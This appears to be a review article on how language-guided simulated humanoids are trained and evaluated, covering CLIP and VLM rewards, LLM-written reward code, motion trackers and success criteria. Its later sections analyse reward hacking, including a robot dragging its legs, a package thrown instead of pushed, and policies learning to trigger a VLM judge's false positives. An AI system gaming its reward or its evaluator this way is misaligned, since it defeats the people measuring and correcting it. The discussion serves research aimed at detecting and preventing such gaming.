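# Evaluating whether language-guided agents achieve the intended behaviour in simulated humanoid control

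## How is a simulated humanoid given a goal in words?

In language-guided humanoid control, a field of robotics and computer animation, a person writes a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and a learning system makes a simulated human-shaped body act on it. This is appealing because anyone can write a sentence, while programming a whole-body movement by hand takes an expert a good deal of trial and error. However, for most sentences nobody has a formula that correctly scores the result, so researchers need another way to decide whether the body did what the writer wanted.

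### The body and its controller

A simulated humanoid consists of rigid parts, such as the trunk, thighs and shins, connected by motor-driven joints. A program called a physics engine computes gravity, contact and momentum to work out where the parts move next. MuJoCo is the most common engine in this literature. The bodies vary in complexity. The Unitree G1, a real 35 kg robot with a simulated twin, has 29 controlled joints. In *Sample, Simulate, Select* (Memmesheimer and Behnke, 2026), the engine updates the G1's physics 200 times a second and the controller issues commands 50 times a second. *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (Soedarmadji, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a body with 206 joints and 700 simulated muscles.

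The kneeling example comes from *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023), which used a standard MuJoCo figure, Humanoid-v4. A virtual camera turns any moment of the simulation into a picture, and several of the methods below have access only to these pictures.

The policy is the trained controller, which takes in the state of the body (joint angles, speeds, orientation) at each step and puts out a command for every joint. Often the command is a target angle, which a simple proportional-derivative controller converts into motor force, as in *Learning from Massive Human Videos for Universal Humanoid Pose Control* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). The proportional-derivative controller pushes harder the further the joint is from its target, and it damps the movement so that the joint does not overshoot. One run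 of a policy in the simulator is called a rollout, and researchers often record it as a video.

Most policies in this field come from reinforcement learning. The policy acts, the training program returns a number after each step, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the numbers add up to more. That number is the reward signal. For a rollout $\tau$ that passes through states $s_t$ with actions $a_t$, the algorithm tries to raise the expected value of

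$$g(\tau;R)=\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $R$ is the reward function and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Rocamonde and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95 for the humanoid, so a reward 20 steps ahead counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. Nothing in the formula mentions kneeling. If the policy is to learn from the sentence this way, the sentence has to get into $R$.

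Training also involves chance. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the policy's initial settings and exploratory movements, and two runs that differ only in seed can end in different behaviour. A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved partway through training. Rocamonde and colleagues trained with four seeds, each for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps, and saved a checkpoint every 128,000 steps. They evaluated the checkpoint with the highest reward out of roughly 300, so they had picked the policy that controls the kneeling humanoid in their videos before any human had rated it.

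### Four routes from a sentence to a movement

The most direct route lets a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes in images together with text, supply the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues used CLIP, which consists of two encoders. One turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector), the other does the same for an image, and training on captioned images has taught them to give matching pairs similar vectors. The CLIP reward for a state $s$ is the cosine of the angle between the two:

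$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s)=\frac{\text{CLIP}_L(l)\cdot \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\lVert \text{CLIP}_L(l)\rVert\,\lVert \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))\rVert}$$

Here $l$ is the sentence, $\psi(s)$ is the camera's image of state $s$, and $\text{CLIP}_L$ and $\text{CLIP}_I$ are the text and image encoders. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. An optional refinement adds a second, neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot", and projects the image vector part of the way onto the line between the two text vectors, so that features unrelated to kneeling affect the value less. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023) presents this setup as a toy model of using one pretrained model to oversee another, a broader idea in AI alignment.

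The reward depends on pixels, so the way the simulator draws things affects it. With the default colours and camera, 36% of the kneeling rollouts passed a human check. More realistic colours raised that to 91%, and a fixed camera angled slightly downwards brought it to 100%.

The formula also scores each frame by itself, which works well for a pose the body can reach and hold but badly for walking. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) replaced CLIP with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The method adds noise to a rendered frame and has the model predict that noise twice, with the sentence and without it. The reward is based mainly on how much the two predictions differ, on the theory that the sentence changes the prediction most when the picture already shows what it describes. A version built on a video generator scores short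 runs of frames, and a humanoid trained with it learned to walk. Rewards from VLMs are still in use, and *Large Reward Models* (2026) applies them to robots that handle objects, such as one putting a toy giraffe into a bowl. For whole-body humanoids, though, recent work more often has the VLM comment on finished rollouts than compute the reward at every step. One reason is the amount of computation needed, since simulators now run thousands of copies of a body in parallel and a large model would have to score them all.

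Reward code avoids that cost. In *Eureka*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), a language model reads the source code of the simulated environment and the task sentence, and writes the reward function as a short Python program. The system samples 16 such programs, trains a policy on each, scores the policies, and hands the best program back to the language model with statistics on how each term of the reward developed during training. It does this five times over, and repeats the whole search five times, which comes to 400 candidate rewards for one task. Text2Reward, from the same year, also has a language model write the code. The prompt can be quite plain. The one in *RF-Agent* (2026) opens by telling the model that it is "a reward engineer trying to write reward functions". What comes back is usually a weighted sum. Soedarmadji and colleagues give the pattern for walking:

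$$r_{\text{walk}} = w_{\text{height}}\, r_{\text{height}} + w_{\text{balance}}\, r_{\text{balance}} + \dots + w_{\text{forward}}\, r_{\text{forward}}$$

For kneeling, the terms might add points for knees on the floor and an upright trunk, and subtract points when a hand touches the ground. Early results were mixed. Ma and colleagues found that Eureka's rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on all nine tasks of a standard simulator suite, which included a two-legged body. Luo and colleagues got a poor result when they gave Text2Reward the goal "a person standing" for a humanoid. The policy scored 10.50 on the benchmark's own standing reward, compared with 287.68 for a policy trained directly on that reward. GPT-3.5 wrote the reward code, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

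This approach is still being actively developed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) places 14 published methods in one framework, as variations on a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating it and revising the reward. The main change since Eureka is that methods now often use a VLM to assess the rollouts. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) use a VLM to split the instruction into subtasks, score each one from the video and explain what went wrong. The reward code is then revised based on those explanations. Soedarmadji and colleagues do something similar with written critiques of the movement.

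Much of the humanoid work of 2026 takes a different course and separates deciding on the movement from executing it. A text-to-motion generator, which has learned from captioned recordings of people, produces a reference motion, meaning a pose for every instant. A tracker, a policy that has learned to follow reference motions in general, then drives the body along it. Memmesheimer and Behnke's pipeline shows the steps:

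1. A generator called MoMask turns the sentence into the positions of 22 human joints, 20 times a second.
2. A retargeting program converts these into joint angles for the G1, whose limbs have different proportions.
3. SONIC, a tracker that had trained on more than 100 million frames of motion capture, tries to reproduce the result under full physics.

Other systems also split the work between a motion generator and a tracker. *ECHO* (2026) runs the generator on a cloud server and the tracker on the robot, and *PartiGen* (2026) focuses on how body parts relate to one another. The model in *Movens-Zero* (2026) accepts music, speech or a reference video as well as text. Mao and colleagues also trained a model that can turn text into joint commands without a separate tracker. *DreamVLA* (2026) combines generated motion with reinforcement learning to produce simulated demonstrations, then uses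 these to train a policy that receives camera images and the instruction itself.

With a generator and a tracker, the training reward no longer depends on the sentence, because the tracker earns reward for staying close to its reference and keeping its balance. If the generator produces a squat for "kneeling", a good tracker will reproduce the squat accurately, and tracking success, the share of references that it follows to the end, will be high. Sometimes the generator instead produces a kneel that fits the words but that the robot cannot perform without losing its balance. *TEXEDO* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates up to 32 candidates, discards those that the tracker would probably fail on, and keeps the remaining one that best matches the sentence. Checking the match is necessary because the motions that are easiest to track tend to be cautious ones that drift away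 from the prompt.

A video model can take the generator's place. *RLZero* (Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) does this in three steps, called imagine, project and imitate. A video model first generates frames of the described behaviour. The system then replaces each frame with the most similar picture from a store of earlier simulator experience, which ties the sequence to states that the body can be in. Finally, a policy that has already learned a wide range of behaviour in that simulator imitates the sequence without further training. The whole process takes about 25 seconds. Sikchi and colleagues used text prompts with a two-dimensional stick figure and some non-human bodies, but used only ready-made videos with the three-dimensional humanoid. More recent work applies the idea to humanoid robots. In *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), a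 video model generates a person performing the action, other software reconstructs the motion in 3D and retargets it, and a policy imitates the result. *Imagine2Real* (2026) uses video models for humanoids that interact with objects. Sikchi and colleagues argue that imitation avoids the weakness of VLM rewards, which a policy can exploit. That seems right, but the policy then depends entirely on the imagined video to show what the sentence means, and they report that their small video model often failed on complex behaviour.

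### When no measurement comes with the task

Some instructions describe something that the simulator or benchmark already measures. For "run forward as fast as possible", the simulator records the speed. For standing, Humanoid-v4 supplies a reward based on the height of the body's centre of mass, and the benchmark that Luo and colleagues used has one based on how straight the spine is. Neither benchmark supplies a reward for kneeling, the lotus position or the splits. A person could write one for kneeling, since the simulator records which parts of the body touch the floor. "Walk cheerfully" is much harder to measure, because speed and balance may be the same as in any other walk and only the manner differs. Such wording does occur in practice. One caption that Memmesheimer and Behnke took from a standard motion dataset describes a figure "walking in place lazily".

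Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, point out that posture and style are often easier to recognise on sight than to write into a reward. They give the resulting mismatch a name, the behavioural gap, and a definition:

$$\Delta_H(r;T)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[d_H(\tau,T)\right]$$

The definition takes the rollouts $\tau$ of a policy trained on reward $r$ and averages their distance $d_H$ from what the user meant by task $T$. Because $d_H$ exists only as a human judgement, no program can compute it during the search, so Sadikoglu and colleagues use a video-language model in its place. Their experiments involve a four-legged robot and simpler simulated bodies but no humanoid, though the same definition applies to humanoids.

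It helps to distinguish the intention of the person who wrote the goal, the sentence, the reward, and the measure later used to evaluate the policy, because each can differ from the others. Ma and colleagues already give the last three separate symbols.

A sentence can leave out part of what the user intends. For example, "a humanoid robot kneeling" does not specify one knee or two, yet Rocamonde and colleagues counted a pose only if both knees touched the floor. The reward can also fail to capture part of what the sentence describes, which allows reward hacking, where an agent gains a high reward without producing the intended behaviour. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that was told to trot but pulled itself along with its front legs and dragged its hind legs, earning a high reward for forward motion.

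The evaluation measure can be flawed independently of the reward. Lee and colleagues told a humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Policies trained on Eureka's rewards threw the package there, and the benchmark counted this as success because it checks only whether the package arrived. Measures can be too loose even for a seemingly easy task like walking. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that a policy can score highly on one benchmark's rewards for walking and crawling without moving as a person would. Two hand-scripted policies scored about as well as the high-scoring trained ones by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place.

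Kneeling has no evaluation measure until someone creates one. Eureka's search requires such a measure because it ranks candidate policies by a score that the benchmark provides. Lee and colleagues' system can work without one, but only by using a VLM's assessment of the video in place of the score.

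## What counts as having performed the task?

Rocamonde and colleagues wrote a success condition for each of their eight humanoid tasks, which a person could check against a video. CLIP received only the prompt, while the human rater used the condition, which in most cases is stricter than the prompt.

| Prompt for CLIP | Condition for the rater |
|---|---|
| "a humanoid robot kneeling" | Both knees touch the floor. The body is neither losing its balance nor kneeling in the air. |
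| "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | The body sits with both knees on the floor and facing outwards, and the feet face inwards. |
| "a humanoid robot standing up" | It stands and does not fall. |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | It stands with both arms raised. |
| "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | It does the side splits on the floor, with its legs stretched along it. |
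| "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | It stands with both hands at the base of the hips. Hands on the chest do not count. |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | It stands with its arms crossed. Hands that only touch do not count. |
| "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | Only one leg touches the floor, and the body keeps its balance. |

The exclusions matter because a frame from the middle of a fall can show bent knees close to the floor, and a rater who knew only the prompt might accept it as kneeling. But the condition for raised arms adds almost nothing to the prompt, so two raters could reasonably disagree about whether arms held out at shoulder height count.

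The condition for success can also be numerical. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, trained the same Humanoid-v4 figure to take up four arm poses. They counted a moment as successful if the torso was higher than 1.1 in the simulator's units and the arm joints were within a distance of 1 of the goal position. Applying this test requires no judgement from a rater, but someone still had to choose the two thresholds, and a pose that barely meets them may not look right to a person.

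### How much of a rollout has to be right

These conditions describe a single moment, but Rocamonde and colleagues' rollouts each last 100 steps, so they needed a second rule. Their rater sorted the rollouts into five groups, according to whether the humanoid met the condition for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps. A rollout succeeded if the humanoid met the condition for at least half of the steps, and the success rate was the share of successful rollouts.

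The main text counts values of "at least 50" steps as successes, but the caption to the figure showing the raw ratings counts only values "above 50 steps". Because there are only five groups, this difference can change the success rate considerably. If 100 rollouts were split evenly among the groups, the success rate would be 60% under "at least 50", which accepts the top three groups, and 40% under "above 50", which accepts only the top two. If all 100 fell into the middle group, the rate would be 100% under the first rule and 0% under the second.

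Both versions also count correct steps regardless of when they occur. A humanoid passes if it kneels for the first 75 steps and then topples over, but fails if it takes 75 steps to get down and then kneels perfectly. The person who asked for kneeling might well prefer the second outcome.

Huey and colleagues avoid the cut-off by adding up the successful steps, so a policy scores more for reaching the pose early and staying in it. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind, whose agents play video games from written instructions, describes tasks that count as complete only if the on-screen sign of success persists for several seconds. Some tasks also limit how many actions the agent may take afterwards, which tests whether it recognises that it has finished. A similar rule for kneeling would require the humanoid to kneel and then stay kneeling.

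### Poses, motions, sequences and manners

Counting correct steps works for a pose because a single moment can satisfy the condition. *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models* (Cachet, Dance and Sigaud, 2024) uses only goals of this kind. Its 256 tasks range from "standing up" to "standing up in Usain Bolt's celebration pose", and each describes how the body, and sometimes a box beside it, is arranged. The method cannot handle juggling or cycling, which have no natural final pose.

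For a continuing motion such as walking forward, the success condition needs a defined forward direction, a required distance and a time limit. The time limit catches failures that a check for falls would miss. *ADAPT* (2026), which presents a text-driven humanoid controller, reports both kinds of failure. Without an added steering method, the humanoid fell when it jogged or walked bent over. When it walked, ran or jogged in place, it stayed upright but ran out of time.

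When an instruction specifies a sequence, success depends on what the agent did earlier as well as its final pose. If the instruction is "kneel, then stand up", a standing body at the end shows success only if it knelt earlier. Huey and colleagues require that scores for such goals be higher when the subgoals are completed in the right order than in the wrong order, and higher when more of them are completed. They show that common ways of matching a rollout to the frames of a demonstration video violate one or the other of these requirements. One method can score a rollout that visits the subgoals in reverse as highly as a correct one, and another can give that same score to a rollout that waits at the second subgoal until nearly the end.

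Their own score starts from $P_{t,j}$, a number up to 1 for how closely the body matches subgoal $j$ at time $t$. From this they compute $C_{t,j}$, which says how well the rollout has covered the first $j$ subgoals in order by time $t$:

$$C_{t,j}=\max\{C_{t-1,j},\; C_{t,j-1}P_{t,j}\}$$

The first term in the brackets keeps credit from earlier in the rollout. The second scales the credit for a subgoal by the credit for the ones before it. With $n$ subgoals, the score at time $t$ is $C_{t,n-1}P_{t,n}$, so a high score requires the body to be in the final pose at that time and to have gone through the others earlier.

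Suppose that, in the kneel-then-stand example, the body's match is always 0.9 for the pose it is in and 0.1 for the other. A rollout that kneels and then stands ends with a score of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while one with the same two poses in reverse order ends with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Huey and colleagues use the score as a training reward, but the two requirements apply equally to evaluation.

A stricter criterion, used by the SIMA Team, counts a chain of instructions as a success only if the agent completes all of them. An agent that completes each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, would then succeed on a chain of five only 59% of the time. The criterion also needs a minimum count for repeated actions, because "waves several times" leaves it unclear whether two waves are enough.

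Manner is the hardest part of an instruction to define. "Slowly" at least refers to speed, but it needs a comparison, since a slow run can be faster than a normal walk. Short steps and a lowered body would be weak evidence that a robot had followed an instruction to move "cautiously", because a robot that has trouble balancing may move this way whatever the instruction was.

### Matching the words, looking natural and staying upright

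Even with a clear condition, "good" can mean at least three things, and a behaviour can do well on one but poorly on another. Text alignment is how well the behaviour matches the words, naturalness is how much it looks like a real person's movement, and physical stability is whether the body carries it out without falling.

In *TEXEDO*, Cao and colleagues measured a conflict between tracking success and text alignment when choosing among 32 generated motions for each prompt. When they picked the motion that the tracker seemed most likely to follow, tracking success rose from 87.3% for a single unselected motion to 99.0%, but text alignment, which VLM judges scored from 1 to 10, fell from 5.72 to 4.92. Picking by text match instead raised alignment to 6.11 but left tracking success at 88.5%. Their own rule, which combines the two criteria, reached 6.05 for alignment and 98.4% for tracking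 success.

They then ran 30 prompts on a real G1 and reported 30 successes, counting a run as a success if the robot finished the trajectory without falling or stopping early. One prompt was "spinning in a circle in the air", and a spin on the ground could also have counted as a success.

Naturalness can also conflict with the prompt. Another of the prompts asks for someone who "stumbles backward in a slow, zombie-like shamble". A smooth, balanced walk would probably look more natural, but it would match the prompt less well. It therefore makes sense to rate the two separately, as *HY-Motion 1.0* (2025) does for a text-to-motion generator. Its annotators scored instruction-following and motion quality, each from 1 to 5.

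*ECHO* instead counts a trial as successful only if the humanoid completes the instructed behaviour without losing balance, falling or exceeding the torque limits of its joints. This is a sensible standard for deciding whether a robot is ready to use, but it is less helpful for diagnosing failures, which could come from misinterpreting the instruction or from falling while carrying it out.

When a system uses a generator and a tracker, it also matters which version of the motion the evaluator examines, because only the executed motion is the robot's behaviour. Memmesheimer and Behnke score text alignment for the generated motion, the version fitted to the robot's body and the motion the robot executes, since content can disappear at each step.

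### Splitting an instruction into parts

Long instructions often produce behaviour that is partly right. To handle this, Cao and colleagues' scoring instructions for VLM judges in *TEXEDO* split each prompt into units of five types:

- an action, such as walking or throwing
- a body part, such as the right arm
- a spatial unit, for a direction, path or target
- a temporal unit, for order, duration or repetition
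- an attribute, for speed, force or mood

Compound verbs have to be split into separate units, so "crouch-walks forward" becomes a crouching posture, a walking gait and a forward direction. Words that add no constraint, such as "a person", do not become units. A simple prompt should yield two to six units, and a compound one up to eight.

The judge labels each unit a match, a partial match or a mismatch, and must choose mismatch if the video does not show enough to tell. With $M$ matches and $P$ partial matches among $N$ units, the share matched is

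$$f=\frac{M+0.5P}{N}$$

A share of at least 0.95 gets a score of 9 or 10, a share from 0.75 up to 0.95 gets 7 or 8, and lower shares get lower scores. For "walk forward slowly", a robot that walks forward at normal speed has two matches and one partial match, so its share is 0.83. Cao and colleagues give it a 7 in their worked example.

Cao and colleagues then cap the score at 3 if the main action is wrong, if the body moves in the opposite direction to the one requested, or if at least half of the units are mismatches, so that correct minor details do not hide a critical failure. They treat the first action in the prompt as the main one, which has an odd effect on compound instructions. The table applies their rules to two invented failures on a prompt from their examples, "carries an object back and then strides sideways to the right".

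| Unit | Type | Robot carries nothing | Robot hops instead of striding |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry an object | action (main) | mismatch | match |
| back | spatial | match | match |
| then | temporal | match | match |
| stride | action | match | mismatch |
| sideways to the right | spatial | match | match |
| **Share matched** | | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Score** | | 3 | 7 or 8 |

Each robot gets one of the two actions wrong, yet the first scores 3 and the second at least 7. The cap seems clearly right for a single-action prompt, but for a sequence it would be fairer to cap the score when any required action is missing.

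A second version of the scoring instructions shows more clearly why a cap is necessary. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the five types and adds them up, with 2 points by default for any type the prompt does not mention. If the prompt is just "a person walks" and the robot stands still, the robot gets 0 for the action and 2 for each of the other four types. Without the cap, it would score 8 out of 10.

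*HY-Motion 1.0* splits each prompt more simply, into yes-or-no questions. For "a person swings their arm while shooting a soccer ball", the questions might ask whether the person is kicking a leg, swinging an arm and appearing to shoot a ball. *MixiMotion* (2026) applies this method to 2,000 prompts and pools all the answers into one score, with no cap for a wrong main action. Its score of 0.835 is the share of questions answered correctly, and the share of fully correct motions may be much lower. If every prompt produced three questions and each wrong answer fell on a different motion, about half of the motions would contain an error. Pooling also gives more weight to prompts with more questions.

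### When the words leave the intention open

Splitting an instruction into parts does not settle what each part means. In a pilot study reported in *NextMotionQA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), three specialists in human motion answered 150 questions from an existing benchmark, each about a clip of a moving figure. On average, their answers matched the benchmark's 52.9% of the time. Agreement was highest on questions about the action, at 65.3%, and lowest on those about body parts, at 37.0%.

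The experts were often confident when they disagreed with the benchmark. On answers that they rated at least 4 out of 5 for confidence, they matched it only 65.5% of the time. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements, they found four recurring causes:

1. Body parts overlap, so a reach can involve "the right hand" or "the right arm".
2. "Right" can mean the actor's right, the viewer's right or a fixed direction in the scene.
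3. Actions run into one another, so it is unclear where "before the turn" ends.
4. A person may do two things at once, such as walking and waving, and the question does not say which one it means.

These questions were about recorded motion, but instructions to a humanoid use the same words. A robot told to "move right" might go to the camera's right and fail a condition that required moving to its own right. The instruction is at fault, so the failure is little evidence of poor control. The same is true when a humanoid kneels on one knee and the condition requires two.

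An evaluator can reduce the problem by fixing these choices before looking at any rollouts. *NextMotionQA* does this for its questions, and its experts rejected any with one of the four faults. An evaluator can also ask the person who gave the instruction. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest using a VLM that can discuss a complex task with the user before it supplies rewards, and the SIMA Team reports that its agent can already ask clarifying questions about ambiguous requests.

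### When the body may be unable to do it

Sometimes an agent fails a clear instruction because its body makes the task difficult or impossible. None of Rocamonde and colleagues' rollouts met the condition for standing on one leg. They suspect that the task is very hard or even impossible for Humanoid-v4 because its feet are round. That is plausible, but it could also be that the CLIP reward doesn't favour the pose or that training failed to find it. Crossed arms also scored zero, in this case because, they think, CLIP cannot distinguish the pose from ordinary standing.

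Training a policy on a hand-written reward for balancing with one foot off the floor could test whether round feet explain the failure. Success would rule out that explanation, but another failure would be inconclusive because the training could again be at fault.

Cachet and colleagues changed the body instead, adding feet to the standard humanoid so it could stand stably. This makes more goals reachable, but results for "standing" on the two bodies come from tasks of different difficulty.

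Their method also makes failures easier to trace. It first searches for a pose that matches the text, then gives that pose to a policy trained to reach whatever pose it receives. An evaluator can inspect the chosen pose before the humanoid moves, and so tell whether a failure came from how the system interpreted the text or from the control or the body. However, for "boxing guard" and "warrior yoga pose", a search that used only the front view chose poses that looked correct from the front, but side views showed that the body could not have balanced in them. A humanoid given one of these targets would fail even if it could easily reach another version of the same pose.

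## Why can the reward rise while the behaviour is wrong?

The search for a boxing guard scored poses from one camera view, and it chose an unbalanced pose that looked right only from that view. Reinforcement learning is a much longer search of the same kind. Rocamonde and colleagues trained each kneeling policy for 10 million steps, and the algorithm kept shifting the policy towards whatever CLIP scored more highly. If the humanoid can reach a pose that scores higher than kneeling, training may well find it.

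### From an incomplete sentence to a wrong score

A sentence usually mentions only a small part of what the body does. If the reward also omits the other movements, side effects of training determine them. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes a clear case, although it used a hand-written reward and no text goal. When Bora removed the penalty on turning the waist while training a simulated humanoid to walk, the waist turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there for every step. This policy earned a higher average reward than a corrected version (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%), so someone reading only the training log would have chosen it. Bora's explanation is that a joint's best position is its limit if turning it further always brings some slight advantage and nothing in the reward opposes it.

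A reward can also measure the right thing but penalise small errors too weakly. For matching a commanded speed, Bora's robot received $\exp(-v^2/\sigma^2)$, where $v$ is the error in speed and $\sigma$ is 0.5 metres per second. When told to stand still, the robot still received 0.85 out of 1 if it drifted at 0.2 metres per second. The robot crept forward because the curve is nearly flat around zero, so even a small gain in balance from stepping forward outweighed the lost reward. Adding a penalty proportional to speed cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

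When a model computes the reward from an image, its score can be wrong. CLIP apparently cannot distinguish "arms crossed" from ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect it has the same trouble with "hands on hips". If so, a policy that only stands already gets nearly the full reward, and training does little to make it move its arms. But 64% of rollouts succeeded at "hands on hips", which suggests that CLIP can distinguish that pose to some extent, since a policy that had learned only to stand would rarely put its hands there.

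How the simulator draws the scene also matters. More realistic colours raised success at kneeling from 36% to 91%, and a better camera angle then raised it to 100%. The sentence, the body and the physics stayed the same, so the most likely cause is that CLIP scored the new pictures more accurately. The experiment did not test the new camera angle with the old colours, so the effect of the camera angle alone is unknown.

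The size of the model made an even larger difference. Rocamonde and colleagues got 0% success at kneeling with each of the three smaller CLIP models they tried, and 100% with the largest. But when Luo and colleagues used the largest model to train a different humanoid on "a person kneeling", with green grass and a blue sky in the background, most of their 25 raters did not accept the result as kneeling. They also used another learning algorithm and trained for only 2 million steps, so the picture may not fully explain the failure.

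Sikchi and colleagues found related errors when they matched generated video frames to simulator images with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Some matches depended on the background, and others swapped body parts that look alike, such as the head and legs of a simple walking figure. A reward based on this kind of similarity could easily have the same weaknesses.

### What training does with a wrong score

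A wrong score does little harm unless the policy encounters it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about language models, argues that strong optimisation makes such encounters likely. An evaluator learns from a limited range of examples, and training pushes the policy towards cases outside that range, where the score is least reliable.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (June 2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm, not a humanoid, to pick up a nut and fit it in place. A VLM judged from the camera images whether the arm had succeeded, and its yes or no was the only reward. The reward rose during training, but true success, which the simulator recorded separately, stayed at zero in all five seeds. The VLM gave many false positives, often when the arm had only picked up the nut, and the policy learned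 to trigger them.

Gumbsch and colleagues measured false positives on another arm task, moving a can. They cut successful demonstrations into clips of different lengths and found that the VLM accepted 26.1% of the clips that ended too early. They then had a second VLM rewrite the task instruction, using three demonstrations to test each version. The best version reduced false positives to 0%, but it also reduced the share of finished attempts that the VLM recognised from 100% to 68.8%. Policies trained with the new instruction succeeded more often. This seems a sensible trade, because a missed success mostly slows learning, whereas a false positive reinforces the wrong behaviour. However, the demonstrations contain only competent attempts, and a policy in training can reach states that none of them include, so the false positive rate may be higher there.

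VLMs trained specifically for robotics can make the same kind of mistake. In an example from *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

If researchers then use the same VLM to calculate the success rate, it will probably count the behaviour it mistakenly rewarded as a success, making the published figure too high. A different VLM helps only if it makes different mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can develop the same blind spots when they adapt to each other over several rounds. Rocamonde and colleagues call independent monitoring crucial for this reason, and they had a person rate the final kneeling policy. However, they chose that policy by its CLIP reward, which favours checkpoints that CLIP overrates. Human raters are an improvement,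 but they can also misjudge behaviour because of the camera angle.

### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total from the proxy, the reward used in its place. The two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

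$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

A pair of objectives, $J_1$ and its proxy $J_2$, is hackable if the proxy ranks any two policies in the wrong order. For kneeling, $J_1$ could count the steps with both knees on the floor, and $J_2$ could add up CLIP's scores. The pair is then hackable if even one crouching policy gets a higher CLIP total than a kneeling one.

Leaving one detail out of a proxy reward can be harmless even when leaving out two is not. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. As long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, this proxy never ranks two policies in the wrong order. A proxy that counts only the attic does, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

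Even the two-room proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A policy that always cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, gets 1.9 from the proxy and is worth 2.9 to the owner. A policy that cleans just the attic and bedroom gets 2 on both counts, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Their proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, whereas a humanoid's joint angles vary continuously, but it would be surprising if this more complicated case were safer.

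By this definition nearly every useful proxy is hackable. That makes the label a poor guide to how likely trouble is, and Skalse and colleagues say themselves that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their standard for a safe proxy too restrictive and proposes a definition closer to practice. It starts from a reference policy, and it considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), such a proxy $\tilde r$ is hackable if

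$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r})<J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that does best on the proxy. Under this definition, hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy just stands, a humanoid that also just stands when told to cross its arms has not hacked the reward, because it does no worse. For judging whether a humanoid followed an instruction, it is more useful to count any high proxy reward without the intended behaviour as reward hacking.

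### What happens when training goes on too long

A proxy may be a good guide early in training and a bad one later. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how common this pattern is. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids with up to 14 squares on a side, and gave each one a true reward and a series of proxies that differed from it more and more. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

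Geometry can explain how training on a proxy reward can at first raise the true reward and later lower it. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving along the proxy's direction at first increases both. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can go no further in that direction. Training then continues along the face in whatever direction still increases the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

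When a humanoid is told to walk, learning to stay upright might improve both the picture score and the walking. Once it can reliably stay upright, further gains in the score may come from holding a pose that looks good in a picture.

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping in time. Training should end at the first step where

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert M_\tau R_1\rVert$$

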